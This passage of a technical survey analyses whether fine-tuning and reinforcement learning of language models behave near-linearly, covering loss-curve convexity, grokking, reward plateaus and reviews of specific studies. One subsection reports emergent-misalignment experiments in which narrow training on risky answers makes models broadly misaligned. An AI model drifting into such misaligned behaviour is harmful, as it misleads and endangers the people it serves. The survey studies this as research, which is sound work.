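where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The last expression cannot be negative because L is convex. The loss therefore falls fastest at the start and never speeds up, so a plateau followed by a faster fall is impossible. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025), in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, give this proof and extend the result to smooth convex functions that lack second derivatives.

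With squared loss, the curve has an explicit form:

L(t) = Σ cₖ e^(−2λₖt),

where λₖ is the kernel's k-th eigenvalue and cₖ is the initial loss along that component, which is never negative. The logarithm of such a sum is convex too, so the percentage by which the loss falls per unit of time can never increase. If a loss takes 100 steps to halve and then only 50 to halve again, exactly linear training with squared loss and small constant steps cannot have produced it, even if the curve has no visible plateau.

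This stronger rule does not hold for cross-entropy. If a linear model with one output score starts by giving the right answer a probability of 1%, its loss is falling at nearly twice the initial percentage rate by the time that probability reaches 30%. The ordinary loss curve is still convex.

Real training takes finite steps. Barzilai and colleagues prove that gradient descent gives a convex loss curve for any constant learning rate up to 1.75/M, where M is the greatest curvature of the loss. Between 1.75/M and 2/M, the loss still falls at every step, but the curve may not be convex. Their counterexample is a loss that is quadratic on one side and straight on the other, with M = 1. Starting from −1.8 with a learning rate of 1.9, the first step lowers the loss by 0.50 and the second by 1.08. *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (Le, 2025) shows that for squared loss in a linear model, the curve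 stays convex up to 2/M.

Le also proves that if each gradient can be off by even a small percentage, no learning rate guarantees a convex curve. A first step 5% too short followed by a second 5% too long is enough to break convexity. Training on random batches always involves such errors, so the prediction applies to the smoothed curve, and small bumps do not contradict it.

### What the theorem does not cover

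The theorem is about the total loss on the training data. The error on a new input, or on a single training example, can start flat and then fall. For example, in a linear model with two kernel components of eigenvalues 1 and 10, the error on some input could be (10e^(−t) − e^(−10t))/9. This starts at 1 with zero slope, because learning the fast component at first worsens the prediction as fast as learning the slow one improves it. The error then falls fastest at about t = 0.26.

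Supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy meets the theorem's condition on the loss. DPO meets it only in special cases, such as when the preferred and rejected answers are single words after the same prompt. The difference between their log-probabilities then equals the difference between their scores, so the loss is convex. In longer answers, later words follow different contexts, so the terms that normalize the probabilities no longer cancel and the loss may not be convex.

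The theorem also does not apply to a kernel that grows without changing direction. This growth acts like a rising learning rate, so the fall in loss can speed up, by at most the factor by which the kernel has grown. The high alignments that Wang and colleagues measured therefore do not rule out a plateau in the loss.

### The product of two weights

The two-weight model, taken at x = 1 so that f = ab, breaks the rule. Let the target be 1, the loss ½(1 − ab)², and the two weights equal at the start, and write u for the output ab. The kernel a² + b² is then always twice the output, so gradient flow gives

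du/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − u) = 2u(1 − u).

The loss falls at rate 2u(1 − u)², which increases until u = 1/3 and then decreases, so a run that starts below 1/3 begins slowly and then speeds up. The table compares the loss for two starting outputs with the loss of the model linearized at each one.

| Time | Start at 0.01 | Linearized at 0.01 | Start at 0.5 | Linearized at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
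| 1 | 0.433 | 0.471 | 0.0071 | 0.0169 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.452 | 0.00016 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.435 | 0.000003 | 0.00031 |

When training starts from 0.01, the loss hardly moves at first, then reaches a peak rate of decrease fifteen times its initial rate. When training starts from 0.5, the loss falls fastest at the start and its curve has no plateau, yet the kernel doubles during training. A lack of stages therefore doesn't show that training was lazy.

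The change in the second run is visible in the percentage rate, which equals 4u and so doubles from 2 to 4 as the output u rises from 0.5 to 1. In the linearized model, the rate stays at 2. Plotting the loss on a logarithmic axis can therefore show nonlinearity that can't be seen on an ordinary plot, but only with squared loss, and only after ruling out changes in the step size.

### Saddle-to-saddle learning

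The plateau in the first run comes from a saddle point at a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero even though the loss can still be lowered. A network with many such products can pass close to one saddle after another. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare a sum of products with an ordinary linear model. In the linear model, every component improves from the start. In the sum of products, each component barely changes at first and then rises along an S-shaped curve, with the components most strongly correlated with the target rising first.

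Suppose two products start at 0.0001, with targets of 1 and 0.5 and inputs of the same size. They reach half their targets at times 4.6 and 8.5, so the first is nearly finished before the second has made much progress. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle or incremental learning. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes the resulting curves as piecewise constant, with a sharp transition whenever the network learns a new feature.

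The theory is most complete for networks without nonlinear activations that start from very small weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has established the full sequence of saddles for deeper nonlinear networks in general. However, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) characterizes the first escape from a saddle and cites experiments that found several plateaus. Pretrained weights are far from zero, so full fine-tuning need not start near such a saddle.

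A LoRA adapter starts with one factor at zero. In the model of a rank-one adapter with 768 inputs and s = 1, the loss starts to fall faster during training whenever the output has to change by more than √(6/768), or about 0.09. For a change of 2, the loss reaches about sixteen times its initial rate of fall before slowing down. A plateau in a LoRA run is therefore evidence against linearity in the adapter's weights, but not against linearity in the weight change BA.

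### Steps on a logarithmic time axis

A single decaying exponential looks like a step on a logarithmic time axis. The loss along a component with eigenvalue λ falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value between times 0.05/λ and 1.15/λ. If the next eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller, a long flat stretch separates the two drops. On a linear time axis, the same curve is convex and has no stages of the kind the theorem rules out.

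*The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) proves that some fixed kernels produce such a staircase. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the kernel's eigenvalues form groups separated by factors of about d. The model learns the linear part of the target first, then the quadratic part, and so on. With d = 100, between times of roughly 100 and 10,000, the model would have learned the linear part but not the quadratic part. Once the time far exceeds the number of training examples, the training error goes to zero and the model stops learning more complex parts of the target.

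Predictions can therefore change from simple to complicated even if the kernel is fixed. The digit kernel of Jacot and colleagues had a large gap after its first eigenvalue, followed by a much smaller one. If fine-tuning kernels have similar gaps, a logarithmic plot would show one clear early step.

### Jumps in scores with a threshold

Accuracy can jump while the loss falls smoothly, without any change in how the model learns. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023), a linear model learns to imitate another linear model on random inputs, and a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. If the errors are normally distributed, the accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where L is the loss and erf is the error function. For example, if ε is 0.001 and the loss starts at 1 and falls tenfold in each unit of time, the accuracy rises from 2.5% to 8%,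 25%, 68% and then 99.8%.

Tests that require every word of an answer to be right can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If an answer has 20 words and the model gets each one right independently, raising the chance per word from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 12% to 82%. So a jump in such a score is weak evidence of a new feature unless the loss also fell abruptly.

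### Grokking with and without new features

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. It first drew attention when a small transformer trained on arithmetic fitted its training examples early and then, much later, suddenly generalized. Many researchers took this as a sign that the network had replaced memorization with understanding.

Levi and colleagues show that a linear model can also grok, reaching high test accuracy long after high training accuracy. The model learns slowly along directions in which the training inputs vary little. Errors along these directions have little effect on the training loss but their full effect on the test loss, so the test loss lags behind. They derive an approximate formula for the delay in accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 40 steps when the training examples outnumber the input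 dimensions ten to one, and about 56,000 steps when there are only 11% more examples than dimensions. In this setting the test loss is also a sum of decaying exponentials with positive weights, so it falls smoothly and only the accuracy jumps.

Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, gives a second mechanism for delayed generalization. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study a linear model on fixed features with more weights than examples. The training data leave many directions undetermined, and random starting weights in those directions spoil predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay removes these random weights, at a rate proportional to its strength. They prove that the model fits the training data early, generalizes poorly for a long time and eventually generalizes well. Weakening the decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. For classification, *Statistical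 Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points to long delays when a linear model can barely separate the data, because nearly flat directions slow the optimization.

In other cases, grokking involves learning new features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network to learn a quadratic function. The network first approached the solution that kernel regression finds using the network's initial features. Its features later aligned with the target, and the test loss fell. Multiplying the output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay before generalization, while a small constant removed it. The same constant controlled grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Grokking also occurred without weight decay while the weight norm was growing,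 so weight decay cannot explain every case.

Kumar and colleagues compared the network's test loss with the lowest test loss from kernel regression using the initial kernel, which can help distinguish the two kinds of grokking. A linear model trained with squared loss and no weight decay ends up at a kernel regression solution, so a late fall well below that level suggests new features, while a delay alone does not. The same comparison would work for fine-tuning with the pretrained kernel in place of the random one, but it tests only the end result, and the regression must use the same data and a suitable loss.

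The lazy-to-rich explanation also means that early measurements can be misleading. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift driven by weight decay. A fine-tuning run whose kernel barely moved while fitting the data could still leave the lazy regime if training continued long enough.

### Plateaus in expected reward

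Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward, which is not a concave function of the model's scores. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves this even for a single choice among fixed actions. The convexity theorem therefore does not apply to reward curves, and the reward can plateau for a long time even when the model is exactly linear.

Take a model with one trainable score z that succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent on the expected reward moves z at that rate, so

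dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Under reinforcement learning, the success probability p grows about 640 times more slowly at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. The score z is itself a weight of the model, so the kernel is exactly 1 throughout training. Supervised training on the correct answer instead moves z at rate 1 − p, which gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)². Reinforcement learning has an extra factor of p because the model has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from it.

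How long the plateau lasts depends on the algorithm. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) analyzes updates that limit how far the distribution of answers moves at each step, measured by KL divergence. Under these updates, the success rate p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times a weight, which is 1 for standard policy gradients and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. The table gives the time each method needs for two parts of training. The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

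| Training rule | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% | First time ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, gradient on one score | 2.5 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward, gradient on one score | 94.9 | 26.6 | 3.6 |
| Expected reward, limited KL divergence | 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| GRPO weights, limited KL divergence | 0.44 | 1.85 | 0.2 |

These calculations assume an unlimited number of sampled answers. In practice the number is limited, and GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every answer fails. With 16 samples per prompt and a success rate of 1%, this happens 85% of the time. Heckel and colleagues account for this by giving more weight to time spent at low success rates, which brings back some of the slow start.

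Reward can even rise in several steps while the kernel stays fixed. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study a model that must choose one action in one context and the opposite action in another. Its scores are linear in its weights, and a shared weight makes progress in one context push the other back. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, then

dp₁/dt = 2p₁²(1 − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂),

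and p₂ follows the same equation with the roles exchanged. The context with the better start improves first and suppresses the other. Total reward then flattens, and it rises again only when the second context recovers. With eight contexts, they observed a sequence of plateaus, each much longer than the last. Supervised training of the same two-context model had none.

The mix of training problems can also create plateaus. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, train a simplified transformer by rewarding only correct final answers. If the problems range smoothly from easy to hard, progress on each level makes the next one learnable and the reward rises steadily. Large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus and sudden jumps. Their transformer learns its attention pattern and is not linear in its weights, so this is not an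 example of lazy training. But the result suggests comparing different mixes of problems before attributing a jump to a change in features.

### Optimizers, schedules and the order of the data

If Adam rescaled gradients by fixed factors, the loss curve of a linear model would still be convex. The curve is also convex under SignGD in the limit of small steps, because the second derivative of the loss is then η² sᵀHs, which cannot be negative. Here s is the vector of gradient signs.

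But Adam's rescaling changes over time, which can produce a plateau. With the common setting in which the running average of squared gradients covers about 1,000 steps, a single gradient 100 times the usual size shrinks the updates to that weight by a factor of about 3.3. The updates take a few thousand steps to return to their usual size, and the loss can fall faster as they do. Momentum can also make the loss curve non-convex, because the weights take time to build up speed and can overshoot the minimum and swing back.

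Adam does not remove the reward plateau either. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that a prompt contributes almost no expected gradient when its sampled answers all receive nearly the same reward. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so such a prompt still contributes very little to the update compared with the others.

A learning-rate schedule changes how far training progresses per step. When a warm-up raises the rate linearly from zero, the learning rates in its first half add up to only a quarter of the warm-up's total, and the loss curve starts flat even in a linear model. Under plain gradient descent, plotting the loss against the sum of the learning rates so far corrects for this.

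The correction fails when the learning rate drops late in a noisy run. Random batches keep a linear model bouncing around its minimum, and for small steps the resulting excess loss is proportional to the learning rate. Cutting the rate tenfold removes about 90% of that excess. The loss can therefore plateau and then fall quickly as the noise subsides, even though the model has learned nothing new. Comparing the run with one at a constant learning rate would reveal this.

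The order of the data matters because the theorem assumes one fixed objective. If the examples for a skill arrive only after step 1,000, the loss on that skill may stay flat until then and drop afterwards. Repeated passes through the data can also produce a staircase in the recorded loss. Suppose the kernel between any two different examples is zero, each visit to an example halves its error, and the software records the squared loss just before each visit. The recorded loss is 1 throughout the first pass, 1/4 throughout the second and 1/16 throughout the third, but the loss on the whole training set declines steadily during each pass. Researchers should therefore look for stages in the loss on a fixed set of training examples.

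### Degeneracy in a linearized model

Hoogland and colleagues measure complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, the study of statistical models in which different weights can give the same predictions. The LLC describes how the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value changes as ε shrinks. This volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. A low LLC means that the loss landscape is degenerate, so many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

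The LLC can vary across the parameter space of a nonlinear model. Take f = a², the product model with its two weights tied. If the target is 1, the loss is roughly quadratic near a = 1, so the region with loss below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. If the target is 0, the loss is ½a⁴, so the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

In a linearized model, the gradient features are the same at all weights. Suppose they span r independent directions that affect the predictions. With squared loss, the loss has a fixed curvature along each of these directions and is flat along all others, so the LLC is r/2 at every minimum. With cross-entropy, the curvature varies with the model's confidence, but the number of curved directions does not, so the LLC is still r/2 at any finite minimum. The LLC is therefore constant and cannot change in steps.

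Singular learning theory uses the local learning coefficient (LLC) to explain stages in Bayesian inference. With n examples, the posterior concentrates in the region of weights that approximately minimizes nL + λ log n, where L is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. If one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher, the posterior concentrates in the simpler region until n reaches about 9,100, and in the more accurate one after that. In a linearized model, all the minima form one flat, connected set with the same LLC, so the posterior has no second region to move to.

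That argument is about how a Bayesian posterior changes with more data, and it applies to gradient descent only by analogy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compared the two in a small autoencoder, and Hoogland and colleagues cite it as evidence that both change through rapid transitions in that model. They say the general connection is not yet understood.

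A further complication is that they estimate the LLC throughout training, although the definition covers only minima. Their estimator lets the weights wander randomly near their current values and records how much the loss rises. In a linearized model with squared loss, working out the average for one curved direction gives

a/(2(a + γ)) − (ad²/2) × (1 − γ²/(a + γ)²),

where a is proportional to the curvature, γ is the strength of the pull toward the current weights, and d is the distance from the minimum. As d shrinks, the estimate rises, even though the true coefficient is constant. If the curvatures are far apart, the estimate can also rise in steps on a logarithmic time axis, which is the axis Hoogland and colleagues used to find their stages.

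Under gradient flow, however, the estimate for this model cannot fall. In the language model, it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the induction circuit was forming. It also fell during two long stages in the training of a second transformer, which learned to do linear regression from examples in its context. With squared loss, a fall during fine-tuning would be stronger evidence against near-linear training than a rise or a plateau, provided the estimator's random sampling was accurate. With cross-entropy, a fall is weaker evidence, because growing confidence reduces the curvature and can lower the estimate in a linear model too. Applying the estimator to a linearized run on the same task would show how much of the change can be explained only by nonlinearity.

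## Stages and smooth change observed in post-training runs

The studies in this section tracked language models through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but none reports a neural tangent kernel or a comparison with a linearized model. Their only evidence about near-linearity is the shape of their curves. If the gradient features are fixed, the steps are small and steady, and the loss is convex, the training loss cannot level off and then fall faster. None of the studies reports a loss curve that does. They do report abrupt changes in thresholded scores, rewards and internal measures, but a near-linear model can produce all of these.

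### Emergent misalignment

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) aimed to extend work by Turner and colleagues (2025) on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad data such as insecure code. They report that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition to misaligned behaviour and a spike in the size of the gradient while training a rank-one LoRA adapter.

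Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One setup used a single rank-one adapter with α = 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model, with α = 64 and half the learning rate. Under the usual rule s = α/r, the adapter scales are 256 and 2, respectively, so the rank-one adapter should stay closer to linear in its own weights.

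Each run had three phases of about 700 steps, either risky-safe-risky or safe-risky-safe, to test for hysteresis, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on its earlier training as well as its current data. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps and evaluated some of them by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A judge model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

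A threshold like this can make a steady change look sudden. If alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and their mean falls from 60 to 40 to 20, the share of scores below 30 rises from 0.1% to 16% to 84%.

The misalignment rate rose sharply as soon as training on risky answers began. This is compatible with near-linear training, in which outputs often change fastest at the start. When the data switched to safe answers, the rate dropped within 40 examples and stayed low even when training returned to risky answers, which looked like strong hysteresis. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again.

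The internal measures did not show a clear transition either. The gradient norm spiked at about steps 700 and 1,400, where the data changed. Its only other spike came at about step 200, which the researchers regard as spurious. They also measured how sharply the adapter's path turned at each checkpoint, using the cosine between the displacements from that checkpoint to the weights five steps earlier and five steps later. This cosine is −1 on a straight path and +1 if the path doubles back on itself. The cosine spiked at step 200 in the first phase but not in the later ones, and the spike did not coincide with a change in misalignment. According to the figure labels, however, the turning measure came from the rank-one adapter and the misalignment rate from the rank-32 adapters, so this mismatch is weaker evidence than one within a single run would be.

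Even a reliable turn in the weights would not show that features had changed, because the weights of a linear model can turn while its features stay fixed. If such a model has two components with equally far to go, and one learns a hundred times faster than the other, its path turns by almost 80 degrees while the remaining distance along the fast component shrinks about a hundredfold. Noise also affects the measure, since the expected cosine is about 0.5 if the weights merely scatter at random around a fixed point. The researchers give a learning rate for each setup but no schedule, so a change in step size could also have contributed to the spike.

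### Fast reversal and faster relearning

Huang and colleagues, whose theory of safety training assumes a relatively stable kernel, also trained base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with two to eight billion weights, first towards safe or misaligned behaviour and then the opposite way. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The second stage quickly returned behaviour to where it had started, however long the first stage had lasted.

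In a third stage they trained on the original data again, starting from checkpoints whose scores were closest to the original baseline. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the model relearned. They measured the probability of positive sentiment and the share of answers that a classifier judged safe or misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a problem with answer lengths, which is a reason to check for the same problem in any experiment of this kind.

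Both effects can occur in a linear model with a fixed kernel. Suppose a behaviour score is the sum of two parts, each starting at zero with a target of 0.5. One part learns at rate 1 and the other at rate 0.01. The score reaches 0.8 at time 92. If training continues to time 100 and the targets then switch to −0.5, the score returns to zero after 1.6 units of time. If the first stage lasts 10 units instead, the return takes 0.8 units, so reversal is fast in both cases.

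After the longer first stage, the score is back at zero because the fast part, now at −0.30, cancels the slow part, still at +0.30. When the original targets return, the fast part recovers almost immediately, and the score reaches 0.8 after 4.3 units instead of 92. Huang and colleagues note a similar link between their effect and the residue that earlier tasks leave in linear models. Fast reversal and fast relearning are therefore compatible with near-linear training and do not help distinguish it from feature learning.

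### Jumps in the ranking of words

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) report the sharpest jumps. They fine-tuned five models, with 70 to 410 million weights, on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close competitor. In one sentence, someone sees thirty years of work reduced to "ashes", and the competitor is "rubble".

Their main measure combines the model's predictions with the similarity between words:

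Φ = Σ pᵢ(Gᵢg² − Gᵢc²).

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i. The model represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. Gᵢg is the cosine between the embeddings of word i and the correct word, and Gᵢc is the cosine between the embeddings of word i and the competitor. A positive Φ favours the correct word.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni fully fine-tuned SmolLM-360M for 50 steps and computed Φ after each one. They defined sharpness as the largest change in one step divided by the average change. Sharpness was 33.7 for "longing" against "yearning", whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.85, and 4.3 for "purpose" against "meaning", whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.30. In LoRA runs measured after each epoch, Φ changed sign while the cross-entropy loss kept falling smoothly.

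They concluded that these jumps arise entirely in the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, while the scores themselves change smoothly. They rejected the idea that the jumps were phase transitions in the geometry of the embeddings, because jumps also occurred in Pythia-70M under LoRA, which left the embeddings frozen.

Freezing the embeddings rules out their movement as the cause, but the reported numbers do not support the softmax explanation. At the jump for "longing", the probability of the correct word rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step, while its measured lead over the competitor grew by only 0.009. The odds of the correct word therefore rose from about 1 to 19, which requires its score to rise by at least ln 19, or about 2.9, relative to some other word's score. The softmax cannot produce such a jump from scores that barely move. The measured lead covers only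 one competitor and ignores differences in embedding length, so it could easily have missed the change. The reported value of Φ after the jump, 0.95, also conflicts with the definition of Φ, which limits it to about 0.53 for a pair with a cosine of 0.85.

If some score did jump by 2.9 after eight steps with little change, it would be the closest thing in these studies to evidence against near-linear training. But the order of the data is another possible cause of the jump. Each step used one sentence, and the ten sentences always came in the same order, so the ninth step trained the model on the sentence ending in "terror", not the one ending in "longing". Prakash and Dontabhaktuni did not test other orders. Repeating the run with the sentences shuffled or in one batch, and recording the raw scores of all the words, would show whether the jump remains.

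They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in three models, at the same learning rate in the SmolLM experiment. The number of sentences with sharp jumps, out of ten, was:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-2-medium | 10 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 10 |

LoRA learns more slowly than full fine-tuning as well as freezing the embeddings, so the first two rows do not establish that freezing the embeddings removes the jumps. In SmolLM, LoRA needs a learning rate about 35 times higher than full fine-tuning to change the ranking within the same training budget. Two of the nine sentences analysed under LoRA did not change their ranking in 50 steps. The researchers could not explain the result for LLaMA, whose embeddings were also frozen.

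Training speed probably also explains the effect of a lower learning rate. With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002, Φ generally became positive after about four epochs, while at 0.00005 it stayed negative for all ten. Multiplying learning rate by epochs, ten epochs at the lower rate equal only two and a half at the higher one, so the missing transition can be explained without a threshold.

A change in ranking does not require new features. Suppose the correct word's score starts one unit below its competitor's, and a linear model raises it by 0.1 per step relative to the competitor's. Counting only these two words, the correct word's probability rises smoothly from 27% to 50% after ten steps and 73% after twenty, but its rank changes abruptly at step ten.

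The loss can also fall without any change in rank. If the correct word rises from 10% to 40% while its competitor rises from 50% to 55%, the loss drops from 2.3 to 0.9, but the correct word is still second. Similar embeddings make this more likely. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni show that when the embeddings are fixed and the last hidden state follows its own gradient, the correct word's lead initially grows at a rate proportional to 1 − G, where G is the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings. "Purpose" should therefore gain on its competitor about 4.6 times as fast as "longing" does, a difference that comes from features that existed before fine-tuning.

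### Nearly straight paths in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. Several papers report that this kind of training moves a model steadily in one direction.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, examined twelve runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training steps, and did the same for the log-probability of each word in a fixed set of reasoning texts that the starting model had written. The median R², which is 1 when the line fits perfectly, ranged across runs from 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and from 0.73 to 0.84 for log-probabilities. The learning rate was constant, so changes in it did not create or hide any stages.

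Wang and colleagues treat an R² above 0.7 as strong linearity. But some paths that are far from straight pass this test:

| Path of a weight during training | R² of the best line |
|---|---|
| One abrupt jump halfway through | 0.75 |
| Exponential approach, 92% complete by halfway | 0.74 |
| Growth with the square of time | 0.94 |
| Growth with the square root of time | 0.96 |

A typical value of 0.8 therefore doesn't rule out stages. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning, where the median for weights was 0.43, is also hard to interpret because the supervised run used a different model, a different dataset and a learning rate of 0.001, which is a thousand times the usual rate in the reinforcement learning runs.

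The proposed cause of the straight paths is noise. One reward for a whole answer gives little information about which words were good, so only frequent patterns add up over many steps. To test this, Wang and colleagues added noise to supervised training by reversing the sign of the loss on random words. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell again when they added more noise. The rise supports a role for noise, but it closed less than half of the gap to most of the reinforcement learning runs. They also prove that the GRPO gradient keeps nearly the same direction, but the proof assumes lazy training, so straight paths are not independent confirmation that training was lazy.

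In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a closer fit by looking at whole weight matrices. They saved all 500 checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For each matrix, they found the direction that best captured its changes since the start, then measured how far the matrix had moved in that direction at each step. The R² was above 0.98 for most matrices, which rules out every path in the table.

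Even so, part of this regularity comes from choosing the direction after seeing the path. The same procedure, applied to a long random walk in many dimensions, finds a direction that accounts for 81% of the squared distance from the start, and movement in that direction has an R² of 0.96. Forecasting is a better test, because a random walk has no drift that would help predict its next steps.

Wei and colleagues used the first 75 checkpoints to predict later ones. On the MATH benchmark, the starting model scored 48.2%, the model predicted for step 100 scored 67.8% and the one predicted for step 500 scored 71.6%. Actual training to step 500 reached 71.5%. This is good evidence of a steady drift that remains useful long after the observed steps. However, the model predicted for step 100 had already gained 19.6 of the 23.4 predicted points, so only the last 3.8 points tested long-range forecasting.

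The forecasts work only over a limited distance. When Wang and colleagues extended the line through the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose until about step 900 and then declined. They attribute the decline to error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect the further the line is extended. Nonlinearity could also contribute.

Movement that is linear in time is different from a model that is linear in its weights. When the weights of the two-weight model start equal, they follow an exactly straight path, even in the run where the kernel grows about a hundredfold. Conversely, a linear model trained with squared loss usually follows a curved path because it learns some components faster than others.

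Measuring weights and outputs together is more informative. If the weights move in a straight line at constant speed and the scores also change at constant speed, the model is linear along that line, which is the linearization property for one path. The reported fits are too loose to establish this, but Wang and colleagues also found that the second-order term in the change of a representative layer's output was small compared with the first-order terms. The second-order term involves the change in the weights and the change in the layer's inputs together.

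That result favours linearization in the layer examined. But most of the change in the layer's output came from changes in its input, and the gradient with respect to the layer's weights depends on that input. The gradient features may therefore have changed by more than the small second-order term suggests. The fixed texts show how the model's response to its old reasoning changed, but they could miss a new strategy that the starting model never used. Both papers study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so neither shows whether preference training with DPO follows straight paths.

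### Plateaus and jumps in reward

Other reinforcement learning runs make almost no visible progress for hundreds of steps and then improve quickly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) designed programming problems in an invented language so that a model could not have seen them in pretraining. In one family of 742 training problems, the program must recognize sequences that contain a given pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts.

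Training failed when the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, because no attempt passed them all. Sun and colleagues instead began by rewarding the share of tests passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, and they then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved essentially all the test problems.

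The quantity that jumps here is a thresholded score that is also the reward. The reward changed at the start of the plateau, not at the jump, and the paper describes no change in the learning rate at the jump. In a second experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Its success rate stayed near zero and then jumped to about 70% around step 200, so such a jump does not require a change of reward.

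A plateau of this kind is compatible with fixed features, because the expected reward gives little signal when success is rare. Each training step sampled 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 problems. That yields one success every 13 steps at a success rate of 0.01%, and almost eight per step at 1%. Even with unlimited samples, a model with one trainable score and a constant kernel learns slowly at first under GRPO. If its success rate starts at 0.1%, reaching 1% takes 63% of the time needed to reach 90%.

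Other interventions also suggest that the jump depends on the supply of successful answers. Reusing earlier successful answers made the jump happen sooner, but later progress was slower. Earlier training on pattern-matching problems led to near-complete mastery of the target family, while earlier training on equally hard number-comparison problems did not. Under a kernel account, this difference would arise because gradients from the pattern-matching problems are more similar to those from the target problems. Sun and colleagues did not measure that similarity, and learning a new shared feature could produce the same result.

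*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which the starting model never finds a correct answer, using a graph search task. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity or better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier examples to the training data eventually let the same algorithm solve the hard task.

Huang and colleagues' theory links plateaus to gaps in difficulty, and they observed the same pattern when they trained models on multiplication. When the number lengths were spaced in small steps, the models improved steadily, first on short numbers and then on longer ones. When the gaps between lengths were large, performance on long numbers either stayed flat for a long time before jumping or never improved.

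Their theory also shows that a model can change internally while its reward stays flat. In their simplified transformer, training on easy problems keeps sharpening the attention pattern after the model has mastered them, and rewards on harder problems rise only once the pattern is sharp enough. The attention pattern depends nonlinearly on the weights, so this mechanism is a possible alternative to the fixed-feature one. The two produce similar reward curves, but testing a linearized model from the same checkpoint, with the same data and reward, would help tell them apart.

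### Internal measurements across checkpoints

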